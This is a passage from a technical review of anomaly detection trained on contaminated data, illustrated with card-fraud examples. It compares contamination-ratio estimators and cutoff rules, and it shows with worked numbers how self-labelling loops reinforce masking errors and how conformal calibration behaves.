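|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% domestic, 20% foreign | 0% domestic, 100% foreign | 72% domestic, 28% foreign |
| 20% | 80% domestic, 20% foreign | 40% domestic, 60% foreign | 72% domestic, 28% foreign |

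More data wouldn't help, because both explanations predict exactly the same data. The same trick works in general. If normal examples have the distribution P₀, anomalies have the distribution P₁ and the ratio is π, then a ratio of π + γ fits equally well, with anomalies distributed as

P₁′ = (π·P₁ + γ·P₀) / (π + γ).

The new "anomalies" are the old ones plus some examples that look exactly like normal ones. In the table, γ is 10%, but it can be as large as 1 − π, in which case every payment counts as a fraud.

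A bank that uses refinement has no clean sample either, so it can't rule out a ratio of zero. Its customers may simply make 28% of their payments abroad.

Blanchard and colleagues solve this by assuming that the distribution of anomalies contains no share of the normal distribution. This is true in the first row of the table but not in the second, where half of the frauds are distributed exactly like legitimate payments. Under this assumption, the ratio is the smallest one that fits the data, here 10%.

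Even if the assumption is false, the smallest ratio is still a lower bound, and any classifier provides such a bound:

π ≥ 1 − (share of unlabelled examples it calls normal) / (share of clean examples it calls normal).

A classifier that flags every foreign payment gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.72/0.80 = 10% on the share of fraud. With finite samples, the bound needs a margin for error. Blanchard and colleagues also proved that no useful upper bound holds for all continuous distributions, because anomalies can resemble normal examples arbitrarily closely. A bank can therefore find good evidence that its data contain fraud, but not that the data are free of it.

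The assumption, now usually called irreducibility, can hold even when the two groups overlap everywhere. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) points out that this is true of bell curves with different means, provided that the normal examples' curve is at least as wide as the anomalies'. Anomaly detectors usually assume that anomalies vary more than normal examples. If they do, and both groups follow bell curves, the smallest ratio that fits is too low, though only slightly if few anomalies lie among the normal examples.

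According to *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023), almost all estimators of a mixture proportion assume irreducibility or a stricter condition. The paper gives a way to correct them under a weaker condition. But these estimators also need a sample from one of the two groups, normal or anomalous, and data refinement has no such sample. Its cutoff rules therefore assume either a plausible anomaly ratio or a particular shape for the distribution of anomaly scores.

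### Cutoffs based on an expected ratio

The simplest rule is to drop a fixed percentage of the examples, choosing those with the highest scores. *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work typically used 10%.

Yoon and colleagues recommend a percentage between one and two times the expected contamination ratio. They argue that guessing too high is safer than guessing too low, and their tests at 10% contamination support this. Detection got worse as the percentage fell below 10% but was stable when it was somewhat higher. In their image experiments they used twice the true ratio, or 0.5% for clean data, so those results depend on knowing the ratio.

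The percentage applies to each of the five classifiers separately, and the filter keeps an image only if none of them flags it, so the total dropped is higher than the chosen percentage. With 6% contamination, each classifier flags 12% of the images, but the filter drops about 17%.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that a user can often take the expected ratio from domain knowledge, just as a bank would know how common card fraud usually is. But banks know only the rate of fraud they detect, and the frauds that contaminate a training set are the ones they missed.

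### Cutoffs based on the scores

Other rules infer the cutoff from the anomaly scores, on the assumption that anomalies form a visible group or a tail.

**Otsu's method** tries every possible cutoff η and chooses the one that minimises

w₀(η)·σ₀²(η) + w₁(η)·σ₁²(η),

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of examples below and above the cutoff, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances of their scores. Yoon and colleagues use it when the ratio is unknown. They take the share of examples that Otsu's method puts above the cutoff, double it, and use the result as their percentage.

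**The modified z-score** uses the median of the scores and the MAD, which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The cutoff is

median + 3.5 × MAD / 0.6745.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the median absolute deviation (MAD) divided by 0.6745 equals the standard deviation, so this cutoff is 3.5 standard deviations above the median. A few extreme scores barely change the cutoff, because they barely change the median or the MAD.

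**The crossing point** of two fitted Gaussian curves is the score at which the curves are equally high. BAAF, the method that trains a detector on each of several bags, uses this cutoff. For curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the crossing point τ solves

aτ² + 2bτ + c = 0, where

a = 1/σ₁² − 1/σ₂²,
b = μ₂/σ₂² − μ₁/σ₁²,
c = μ₁²/σ₁² − μ₂²/σ₂² − 2 ln(σ₂/σ₁).

If normal scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and anomalous scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, then a = 3, b = 0 and c = −13.4, so the curves cross at 2.11.

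Lee and colleagues compare the two curves without weighting them by how many examples each represents. This makes the rule drop more examples when anomalies are rare. At 1% contamination, the weighted curves would cross at 2.74 instead of 2.11.

The table applies each rule to 10,000 examples with these idealised scores, assuming that the two-curve fit is exact:

| Rule | 1% contamination: anomalies kept (of 100) | 1%: normal examples dropped (of 9,900) | 20% contamination: anomalies kept (of 2,000) | 20%: normal examples dropped (of 8,000) |
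|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 10% | 1 | 901 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Otsu's method, without doubling | 0 | about 4,300 | about 160 | 6 |
| Modified z-score | 11 | 2 | about 670 | 0 |
| Crossing point, unweighted | 3 | 129 | 59 | 104 |

Otsu's method works well at 20% contamination, but at 1% it places the threshold in the middle of the normal examples. A hundred anomalies at this distance add less to the total variance than the ordinary spread of 9,900 normal examples, so splitting the normal examples reduces the variance within the two groups more than separating out the anomalies does. The method works only when the anomalies are numerous or very far from the rest.

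The modified z-score can drop too few examples. At 20% contamination, the anomalies raise both the median and the MAD, which raises the cutoff from 2.78 to 3.58 and leaves a third of the anomalies in the training data.

Otsu's method can work better on real scores than on these bell curves. When Yoon and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10 with 6% contamination, the AUC was 90.6, compared with 91.0 using the true ratio and 85.5 without refinement. On Thyroid, a medical dataset, with only 1.5% contamination, the F1 score was 62.3 with Otsu's method, 63.9 with the true ratio and 50.6 without refinement.

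### Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection

Lee and colleagues combine the modified z-score with the crossing point in Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection (AAR). The method builds on their observation that dropping 5 to 10 percentage points more than the true ratio gave better results than dropping exactly the true ratio. On a contaminated set of handwritten digit images, with 6 as the normal digit, the AUC rose from 92.8 to 93.6 when they dropped 20% of the examples instead of 10%.

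To explain this, they measure the quality of a cutoff by the share of the normal examples' total loss below it, minus the share of the anomalies' total loss below it. They prove that, under some conditions on the shape of the scores, the best cutoff is where the height of the normal curve divided by the height of the anomalous curve equals the normal examples' average score divided by the anomalies' average score. The more the two groups overlap, the closer the ratio of averages is to 1, and the closer the best cutoff is to the point where the curves cross.

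This measure gives both shares equal weight regardless of how many examples are in each group. At 1% contamination, losing 1% of the normal loss counts as much as keeping 1% of the anomalous loss, though there are 99 times as many normal examples. Lee and colleagues themselves found that the crossing point drops too many normal examples when the data are nearly clean, so AAR includes a safeguard. For each batch of training examples, it does the following:

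1. It computes the modified z-score cutoff and gives every example above it a weight of 0.
2. After 15 epochs, it also fits two Gaussian curves to the scores and finds their crossing point.
3. It computes a minimum cutoff, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean of the normal curve, and takes whichever is higher, this or the crossing point.
4. It gives examples between this cutoff and the modified z-score cutoff a weight of 0.1, and all lower-scoring examples a weight of 1.

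In the idealised example with 1% contamination, AAR would drop examples that score above 2.78 and down-weight those between 2.25 and 2.78. Only 61 normal examples would lose any weight, compared with 129 when using the crossing point alone.

Lee and colleagues tested AAR on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), using an autoencoder, an autoencoder with a memory, and Deep SVDD as detectors. When 20% of the training examples were anomalies, AAR's AUC ranged from 0.9 points lower to 1.4 points higher than that of always dropping 20%. On clean data, it was 0.9 to 4.1 points higher than this fixed rule. On images, AAR's main advantage is therefore that it does less harm when there are few anomalies to remove.

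On 30 tabular datasets with 20% contamination, Deep SVDD had a mean AUC of 57.8 with blind training, 64.7 with 10% of examples dropped, 68.0 with the modified z-score alone and 71.3 with AAR. On some datasets, such as wine and musk, probably no cutoff would help, because the autoencoder's AUC with AAR was below 15, so it ranked most anomalies as more normal than most normal examples.

### Estimating the ratio with several detectors

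*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) scores each example with ten different kinds of detector instead of one. It fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to these scores, inferring the number of clusters from the data. It assumes that each cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that a cluster can be anomalous only if every higher-scoring cluster is too.

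The user has to estimate the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that they contain more than 15%. Both default to 1%. The method then produces a probability distribution for the ratio of anomalies, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. Perini and colleagues cap this ratio at about 25%.

On 22 datasets, the mean of this distribution was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other rules. At a typical contamination of 5%, an error of 2.6 points is still about half the true ratio. When Perini and colleagues used the estimates to decide which examples to report as anomalies, F1 was roughly 12% lower than with the true ratio. In a quarter of cases the estimate gave a higher F1 than the true ratio, because the detectors ranked the examples imperfectly.

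Lee and colleagues found that this kind of estimate worked better on tables than on images. On their tabular datasets, it came within half a point of AAR for both autoencoders but fell four points behind AAR for Deep SVDD.

### Automatic rules also contain a choice

A rule that chooses its cutoff automatically still has settings that determine how many examples it drops. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* with a method that sorts training images into groups by how suspicious they look and drops every group except the cleanest. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images corrupted. Nine tenths of the corrupted images had wrong labels.

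The number of groups determined how many images the method dropped but had little effect on how well it ranked them. With two groups, it dropped 10.29% of the clean images, compared with 29.71% with three and 32.78% with four. When Chen and colleagues made all three versions drop the same number of images, about 33.5% of the dropped images were corrupted in each case.

At 40% corruption, the versions still differed after this adjustment, so the number of groups can affect the ranking too. Filters are therefore hard to compare unless they drop the same number of examples. Chen and colleagues also used the true labels to decide which group was the cleanest, which a real user couldn't do.

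### How much a wrong ratio costs

Published results appear to conflict on whether the assumed ratio has to be accurate. Qiu and colleagues found that LOE, which trains against suspected anomalies, lost little AUC on CIFAR-10 when the assumed ratio was wrong by five percentage points. Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues concluded in *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2024) that wrong ratios don't harm robust detectors and sometimes help them. Lee and colleagues warn that a wrong ratio can "severely degrade performance".

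We can learn little about refinement from Masakuna and colleagues' results. They varied the assumed ratio for Isolation Forest, local outlier factor and a one-class support vector machine on six datasets of network traffic, card payments and heart recordings. In the usual implementations of the first two detectors, the ratio only sets the threshold for reporting anomalies. Both still train on every example, so their rankings don't depend on the ratio.

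They also measured accuracy on test sets with about as many anomalies as normal examples, which favours a ratio that is too high. Suppose a higher ratio makes the detector flag another 10% of the normal test examples and another 20% of the anomalies. Accuracy then rises by five points, but a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent would get about 500 more false alarms for each extra fraud it caught.

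Even in this test, a wrong ratio reduced accuracy for all three detectors on the card payment data, and for Isolation Forest on one of the network datasets. Masakuna and colleagues called the study preliminary and left deep models for future work. Two years later, the same group wrote in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that the ratio is "practically impossible to estimate accurately" and that relying on it is a serious point of failure.

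The other two sets of results are more alike than their descriptions make them sound. The table shows how many points AUC fell when the ratio was wrong. The ranges cover Lee and colleagues' three detectors on both image datasets.

| Test | True ratio | Assumed ratio | AUC points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, LOE on CIFAR-10 | various | wrong by 5 percentage points | at most 1.4 |
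| Lee and colleagues, dropping | 20% | 10% | 1.0 to 3.8, compared with assuming 20% |
| Lee and colleagues, dropping | 0% | 10% | −0.1 to 0.9, compared with dropping nothing |
| Lee and colleagues, dropping | 0% | 20% | 1.3 to 4.6, compared with dropping nothing |

Lee and colleagues tested errors in the ratio that were two to four times as large as Qiu and colleagues'. If the drop in performance is roughly proportional to the error, assuming 10% instead of 20% lowers performance by 0.5 to 1.9 points for every five percentage points of error, which is similar to Qiu and colleagues' result.

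The overlap between normal and anomalous examples probably explains much of the remaining difference. Qiu and colleagues' detector used features from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and 10% contamination lowered its AUC by only 4.4 points, so a wrong ratio could do little damage. Lee and colleagues trained their detectors without pretrained features, and 20% contamination lowered theirs by 9.6 to 14.8 points. Dropping exactly 20% recovered only about a quarter to a half of that loss, because the scores didn't separate the two groups well enough.

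In Lee and colleagues' most severe result, Deep SVDD's AUC fell from 92.7 to 84.6 when they trained it on clean MNIST images using LOE with an assumed anomaly ratio of 10%. Dropping 10% of the same images lowered the AUC by only 0.9 points. This fits the earlier argument that a method should flag fewer examples if it trains against them instead of dropping them. The harm also depends on the detector, since LOE didn't lower the autoencoder's AUC.

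A few labelled examples can help estimate the anomaly ratio. *Deep Anomaly Detection under Labeling Budget Constraints* (2023) reports estimates from 40 labelled examples on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with true ratios from 1% to 45%. Most estimates matched the true ratio to within their margins of error, and the paper describes the errors at low ratios as acceptable because LOE tolerates an error of five percentage points.

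If a bank labels 40 random payments from data with 5% fraud, it has a 13% chance of finding no fraud, and its estimate of the fraud rate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. It would have to label 160 payments to halve that error.

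## How self-labelling reinforces its own mistakes

An accurate ratio determines how many examples a method drops, but not which ones. The method picks those using scores from a detector trained on the contaminated data. If the detector's first predictions are bad enough, each later round of training makes them look better justified.

### Labels and model that confirm each other

Each round of refinement has two steps:

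- labels = "anomalous" for the fraction α of examples that score highest under the current model, and "normal" for the rest
- model = the best fit to the examples currently labelled normal

The loop stops changing once a model trained using the current labels predicts those same labels. Neither training nor relabelling uses the true labels, so the loop can settle on any labels that meet this condition, including wrong ones.

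A falling training loss doesn't show that the pseudo-labels are right, because the loss measures only how well the model fits examples that its own scores selected.

Self-labelling reinforces its mistakes because each round's training set affects the next model's anomaly scores. If the loop keeps an anomaly, the next model fits it and gives it a lower score, so the loop keeps it again. A normal example that the loop drops gets a higher score, because the next model trains without it, and is dropped again. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Choosing the training set afresh each round lets a dropped example return, but only if its score falls relative to the others.

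### A loop that settles on the wrong answer

This example adds four anomalies, all at 7, to the six normal values from the earlier example, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The detector is again the mean of its training set, and the assumed anomaly ratio is correct, at 40%. In each round, the loop scores all ten values, drops the four farthest from the mean and refits the mean to the remaining six. The loss is the sum of the squared distances between the kept values and their mean.

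| Round | Mean used for scoring | Dropped | Kept | Anomalies among the six kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | −5, −3, 7, 7 | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 7 | 2 | 53.3 |
| 2 | 3.67 | −5, −3, −1, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7 | 3 | 32 |
| 3 | 5 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | −5, −3, −1, 1 | 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 14 |

Round 1 lowers the contamination of the training set from 40% to 33%, as intended, but round 2 raises it to 50% and round 3 to 67%, where it stays. The final detector gives an anomaly at 7 a score of 1 and the normal value −5 a score of 11.

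The correct labelling has a loss of 70, five times as high. The loop would also stay at this labelling, because the four 7s are the values farthest from its mean of 0. It would reach the correct labelling from any starting mean below 1, but blind training starts it at 2.8.

Better optimisation would not help. Trying many starting points and keeping the result with the lowest loss, as the Minimum Covariance Determinant does, would find both answers but select the wrong one, because it has the lower loss.

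The loop fails because the anomalies are bunched together and the normal values are spread out. If the four anomalies were at −20, −9, 9 and 20, the mean would be 0 and the first round would drop all four, even though the data would contain just as many anomalies. Held-out scoring would help little with the 7s, because a random half of the data would usually contain some of them. An attacker could also create such a cluster deliberately.

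### Masking, swamping and a limit on distance

In round 1, the four 7s pull the mean from 0 to 2.8. Each 7 then scores 4.2, while the normal examples −5 and −3 score 7.8 and 5.8. This shift in the mean causes both masking, in which anomalies make each other look normal, and swamping, in which they make normal examples look anomalous.

Masking has a simple mathematical limit behind it. Suppose that a fraction e of the data sits at one point, at a distance d from the mean of the other examples, and that those others have variance s². The overall mean then lies e·d from the mean of the others, so the cluster lies (1 − e)·d from the overall mean. The overall variance is (1 − e)·s² + e(1 − e)·d². If z is the cluster's distance from the overall mean in standard deviations,

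z² = (1 − e)²·d² / [(1 − e)·s² + e(1 − e)·d²] = (1 − e)·d² / (s² + e·d²).

This rises as the cluster moves further away, but it never exceeds (1 − e)/e, because the cluster inflates the standard deviation along with its own distance. So z can't exceed √((1 − e)/e):

| Share of the data in the cluster | Largest possible distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
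| 20% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.2 |

A common rule flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it cannot flag a tight cluster that makes up 10% or more of the data, however far away the cluster is. In the worked example, the 7s lie 0.97 standard deviations from the mean and −5 lies 1.80 away.

The limit also holds for several variables when distances are scaled by the covariance. It is more damaging there because typical examples lie further from the mean as the number of variables grows. The average squared distance from the mean equals the number of variables, so for the 59 Italian wines with 13 measurements, a typical distance is √13, or about 3.6. If the seven unusual wines had been identical, their distance could not have exceeded √(52/7), or about 2.7, and they would have looked *more* normal than a typical wine. This probably helps to explain why none of them stood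 out when distances were measured with the ordinary mean and covariance.

The modified z-score is not subject to this limit, but it also fails if the cluster is large enough. In the worked example, the median is 4 and the MAD is 3, so the cutoff is 19.6 and the rule flags nothing.

### What happens when detectors train on their own labels

Wittkopp (2024), in *A Layered Architecture for Log Analysis in Complex IT Systems*, trained ten methods three times on their own output and measured them after every round. He used three collections of supercomputer logs, each with roughly five million lines. Because monitoring systems often record roughly when a failure happened, he put every line within a few seconds of an abnormal one into an "unknown" set and the rest into a normal set, which therefore had no abnormal lines at the start. With a window of ten seconds on either side, only about 8% of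 the unknown set in the Thunderbird collection was abnormal.

Two of the methods got worse with retraining on all three collections. They were DeepLog, a neural network that learns which log messages normally follow one another, and a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). Both learn only from lines labelled normal. When they mislabelled an abnormal line as normal, they added it to a training set that had been clean, and in later rounds they accepted similar lines too.

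Wittkopp's method and Rocchio, a simple text classifier, improved in every round. They learn from both sets, and each round moved more normal lines out of the unknown set, so the real anomalies made up a larger share of what remained. Decision trees, logistic regression and Invariants Miner, which looks for fixed relationships between the counts of different messages, didn't change. Invariants Miner also learns only from normal lines, so learning from one class doesn't always lead to decline.

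Whether a method improves with retraining is a poor guide to how good it is. With the ten-second window, the best F1 on Thunderbird was 0.96 for DeepLog, which got worse with retraining, and 0.22 for Rocchio, which got better. Those figures come from each method's best round, which can't be identified without the true labels.

Another study tracked the accuracy of the pseudo-labels themselves. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, studied detectors that continue to learn from unlabelled data after deployment. They split the normal examples of 15 tabular datasets into clusters and trained only on examples from the largest one. The test set contained normal examples from every cluster, plus all the anomalies. In each round, their method labels the examples it is most confident about. It trains the detector to reconstruct the supposed normal examples well and the supposed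 anomalies badly, and it adds the supposed normal examples to a pool of known ones. These are the shares of pseudo-labels that were correct on the four datasets they examined:

| Dataset | Label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breastw (tumour samples) | normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | anomalous | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cardio (fetal heart recordings) | normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
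| | anomalous | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| cardiotocography (the same kind of recordings) | normal | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| | anomalous | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| pendigits (handwritten digits) | normal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | anomalous | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that errors don't keep growing, because the accuracy fluctuates instead of steadily falling. That describes the two heart datasets well, but on pendigits the anomaly labels started out nearly all wrong and were then entirely wrong for three rounds. In those rounds, every example the method trained against as an anomaly was actually normal. The normal labels were all correct, but this means little because only 2.3% of that dataset is anomalous and even random labelling would get nearly all of them right.

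Adapting the detector still raised its AUC on pendigits from 41.4 to 73.1, probably because the correctly labelled normal examples included clusters missing from its earlier training data. The best of the other 15 detectors reached 94.5.

Removing parts of the method shows how much of its success depends on safeguards. The table gives AUCs, times 100:

| Version | Mean of 15 datasets | Thyroid dataset |
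|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 78.3 | 86.4 |
| Adaptation without the earlier normal patterns | 65.9 | 28.0 |
| Adaptation without the comparison to nearby known normal examples | 64.3 | 41.9 |
| Full method | 84.1 | 96.3 |

Without either safeguard, the detector performed worse after learning from its own labels than if it had not been updated. On the thyroid data, it ranked most anomalies as more normal than normal examples. Both safeguards tie the detector to what it learned in its original training on normal examples, but refinement has no such clean starting point.

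Huang and colleagues also tried using two small extra networks to remove bad pseudo-labels. Discarding 10, 20 or 30% of the labels lowered both the mean AUC and the mean average precision. Discarding 40% raised average precision from 63.9 to 66.3 but lowered AUC from 84.1 to 82.9. The researchers suspect that the extra networks passed on their own errors.

### Losing rare but normal groups

Suppose the training set is the six normal values plus one more at 9, and the loop drops one value per round. The mean is 1.29, so 9 scores 7.71 and the loop drops it. The mean then moves to 0 and the dropped value's score rises to 9, so the loop never readmits it. The arithmetic is the same whether 9 is a fraud or a legitimate first purchase abroad.

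When a small group of examples lies apart from the rest, a detector trained only on unlabelled data has little information for deciding whether the group is anomalous, such as a kind of fraud, or normal but rare, such as an unusual kind of customer. On pendigits, the normal digits that Huang and colleagues' method wrongly labelled anomalous probably came from clusters missing from the training data.

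This damage can be invisible in overall metrics. If a group makes up 2% of the normal examples, scoring all its members above every anomaly lowers the AUC by at most two points. If refinement also improves the ranking of everyone else by three points, the AUC goes up even though the bank now investigates every payment from that group. A bank can check, without fraud labels, what share of payments the filter drops from each country, branch or type of merchant, but this finds only groups that someone thought to check.

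### No label-free rule for when to stop

Dropping examples makes the training set cleaner only if the filter precision is higher than the contamination ratio of the full dataset. In the worked example, the ratio is 40%, and the filter precision is 50% in round 1, 25% in round 2 and 0% in round 3, so the best time to stop is after round 1.

Nothing the loop can compute without labels shows when to stop. The loss falls in rounds 2 and 3, and the labels stop changing from round 4, which looks like success. Aqeel and colleagues' rule, which drops an example only if its score is several times the median, also fails to find the right moment. In round 1 the highest score is 7.8 and the median is 4.2, so with a multiplier of 3 their loop would stop before dropping anything and leave all four anomalies in place. That is better than running the original loop to the end, but worse than stopping it after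 one round.

Yoon and colleagues stop updating their feature network when its loss stops improving, and Huang and colleagues continue until too few confident examples remain. Wittkopp chose three rounds to reveal trends and leaves the number in practice to "a suitable stopping condition". These stopping rules can detect that a loop has settled or run out of examples, but the worked example also settles, so settling doesn't show that the labels are correct.

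### Pretrained features

A detector reinforces its own labelling mistakes less when it uses features from a network pretrained on other data, but the part of the detector that takes those features as input still trains on the contaminated data.

Das and Bhuyan compared several detectors that all use networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the detectors' AUCs, multiplied by 100, on two sets of factory images. ADL is an earlier method that gives less weight to suspected anomalies and trains against artificial defects. Das and Bhuyan's method builds on ADL and adds ten real, labelled defects per product.

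| Method | MVTec AD, 10% contamination | MVTec AD, 20% | VisA, 10% | VisA, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | 69.4 | 49.7 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| PatchCore | 80.5 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 65.6 |
| LOE with soft labels | 83.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 | 74.4 |
| ADL | 92.4 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 80.7 |
| Das and Bhuyan | 95.7 | 92.9 | 90.8 | 87.4 |

Pretrained features don't protect a detector on their own, as the results for PaDiM and PatchCore show. The ten real defects probably account for some of the last row's lead over ADL, but their share is unclear because the new method also combines three anomaly scores instead of using one. LOE's results aren't strictly comparable because Das and Bhuyan contaminated its training data differently.

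Pretrained features help only if they already separate normal examples from anomalies. They plausibly do for photographs of animals and vehicles, which resemble the images the network learned from. This is less certain for readings from an unusual sensor or a table of payments, for which there may be no suitable pretrained network.

### Evidence added after training

EPHAD, the method of Patra and Ben Taieb that corrects a finished detector, leaves the contaminated training alone. Let s(x) be the detector's normality score for a new example, which is its anomaly score with the sign reversed, and let T(x) be a second opinion that is higher for examples that look normal. The corrected normality score is

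s(x) + T(x)/β.

A larger β puts more weight on the detector and less on the evidence. For images, the evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It compares each image with written descriptions of normal and defective items, such as "missing wire" for a cable, so someone has to know roughly what defects look like.

If the detector's scores represent a density p(x), the correction multiplies it by exp(T(x)/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the result is still a density. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that the corrected density is closer to the density of the normal data than p(x) is, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when the average of T(x)/β over normal examples exceeds log Z.

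The condition can fail even when the evidence favours normal examples. Suppose that the contamination is 10% and that the evidence gives a 1 to 70% of normal examples and 30% of anomalies, and a 0 to the rest. With the default β of 0.5, the average is 1.40 and log Z is 1.65, so the correction moves the density further from the normal data. With β = 5, the average is 0.140 and log Z is 0.136, so the correction moves the density slightly closer. Useful but noisy evidence should therefore get little weight. A user can't check the condition without knowing which examples are normal. Even when the condition fails, a correction can still improve the ranking, because the ranking doesn't depend on the whole density.

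These are some of the results at 10% contamination, as AUCs times 100. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, with one digit as the normal class:

| Data | Detector | Detector alone | CLIP alone | Combined, β = 0.5 | Combined, automatic β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PatchCore | 75.7 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 96.6 |
| MVTec AD | CFLOW | 87.6 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| VisA | FastFlow | 77.8 | 74.5 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
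| VisA | Reverse Distillation | 86.3 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| SVHN | PatchCore | 69.6 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 |

The combination beats both the detector and CLIP in the second and third rows, where the two are about equally good. On CIFAR-10 it improves greatly on the detector, but CLIP alone beats the combination for all seven detectors tested, so a user would do better to discard the contaminated detector. In the last two rows the detector is much better than CLIP, and the correction makes it worse. Patra and Ben Taieb write that, after the correction, three detectors on SVHN surpass both CLIP and their own uncorrected versions, but in their table CLIP beats all three.

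For tabular data, the evidence came from classical detectors such as local outlier factor, computed on the test examples. This evidence is less independent than CLIP's, because the test examples include anomalies that can mask one another. On pendigits, local outlier factor has an AUC of 47.2, and using it as evidence lowered Isolation Forest's AUC from 81.9 to 55.6.

A user without labels also has to choose β. The automatic version sets it by comparing the entropy of the two sources' predictions, as a measure of their confidence. But a detector with masked anomalies can be confidently wrong. The published formulas also seem to have a more basic flaw, because they turn each score into a probability using only its rank among the test examples. Any two sources without tied scores have the same set of ranks and therefore the same entropy, so β should come out at about 1 whatever the evidence.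 Some of the reported results don't look like those of a constant β, so the code may differ from the formulas. Patra and Ben Taieb acknowledge that the automatic version doesn't always improve results and suspect that its probabilities are badly calibrated.

### A few true labels

In the worked example, two human labels are enough to correct the loop, even though neither identifies an anomaly. The two highest-scoring values in round 1 are −5 and −3, and a person who checked them would find that both are normal. If the loop must keep those two, the four farthest of the remaining eight values are the 7s. The loop drops them, the mean moves to 0, and the pseudo-labels are correct from then on.

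Labels can also supply the missing stopping rule. After each round, a bank could check 20 randomly chosen payments among those the filter dropped. If the share of frauds is no higher than the rate the bank expects in its data, the filter is probably not helping. With 20 labels, the estimated share has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, so the check can catch a filter that has gone badly wrong but not one that is slightly off. It also relies on the expected rate being about right.

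Labelling only the top-scoring examples may never uncover masked anomalies, because their scores are low. A bank that finds only legitimate payments among its top suspects learns that its ranking is bad, but not where the frauds are. Some random checks would help, though they find few frauds when frauds are rare.

Labelled anomalies also protect mainly against anomalies of the same kinds. Lv and colleagues calculated what their generative network learns when some kinds have no labelled examples. Suppose that 10% of the unlabelled data are anomalies, that labelled normal examples have the same weight in training as the unlabelled data, and that half of all anomalies are of kinds with labelled examples. In the simplest version of their method, anomalies of the other kinds then make up 2.6% of what the network learns to treat as normal. That is about a quarter of the original 10%, and labelling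 more anomalies of the known kinds wouldn't remove it. The assumption that normal examples and anomalies never overlap is also unlikely to hold for payments.

With only tens or hundreds of labels, a network can also memorise them. To counter this, Lv and colleagues randomly swap a small share of the labels between the normal and anomalous sets during training. They prove that the network still learns the right distribution if the share is small enough.

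### Calibrating on contaminated data

Even a detector with a good ranking needs a threshold for raising alerts. Conformal calibration sets one using a reference set of normal examples that the detector didn't train on. For a new example with anomaly score s, it computes

p = (1 + number of reference examples that score at least s) / (1 + size of the reference set),

and raises an alert if p is at most the target false-alarm rate. If the reference set is clean and new normal examples come from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the target on average, no matter how bad the detector is.

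*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) examines what happens if the reference set also contains anomalies. Suppose it has 950 legitimate payments and 50 frauds, and the target false-alarm rate is 2%. The threshold then lies just below the 20 highest scores. If 10 of those 20 are frauds, only 10 of the 950 legitimate payments score above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is about 1.1% instead of 2%. The bank raises fewer false alarms than its target allows, but it also catches fewer frauds.

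Their proof requires frauds to be overrepresented among the highest scores, and masking prevents this. Even then, the false-alarm rate hardly rises. If none of the 50 frauds were among the top 20 scores, the rate would be 20/950, or 2.1%. Masking mostly reduces the number of frauds detected, because new frauds of the same kind will also score low, and calibration can't improve the ranking.

One way to recover the lost detections is to drop the highest-scoring reference examples, as refinement does. Bashari and colleagues tested this on six image datasets with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal examples, dropping as many examples as there were anomalies. They compared this with having a person check the 50 highest-scoring examples and removing only the confirmed anomalies. The target false-alarm rate was 1%. Detections are given relative to those from the unchanged contaminated set.

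| Reference set | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative detections, 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, used as it is | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| All anomalies removed (needs every label) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Highest scores dropped without checking | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Top 50 checked, confirmed anomalies removed | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples checked, normal ones kept | 0% | 0% | 0 |

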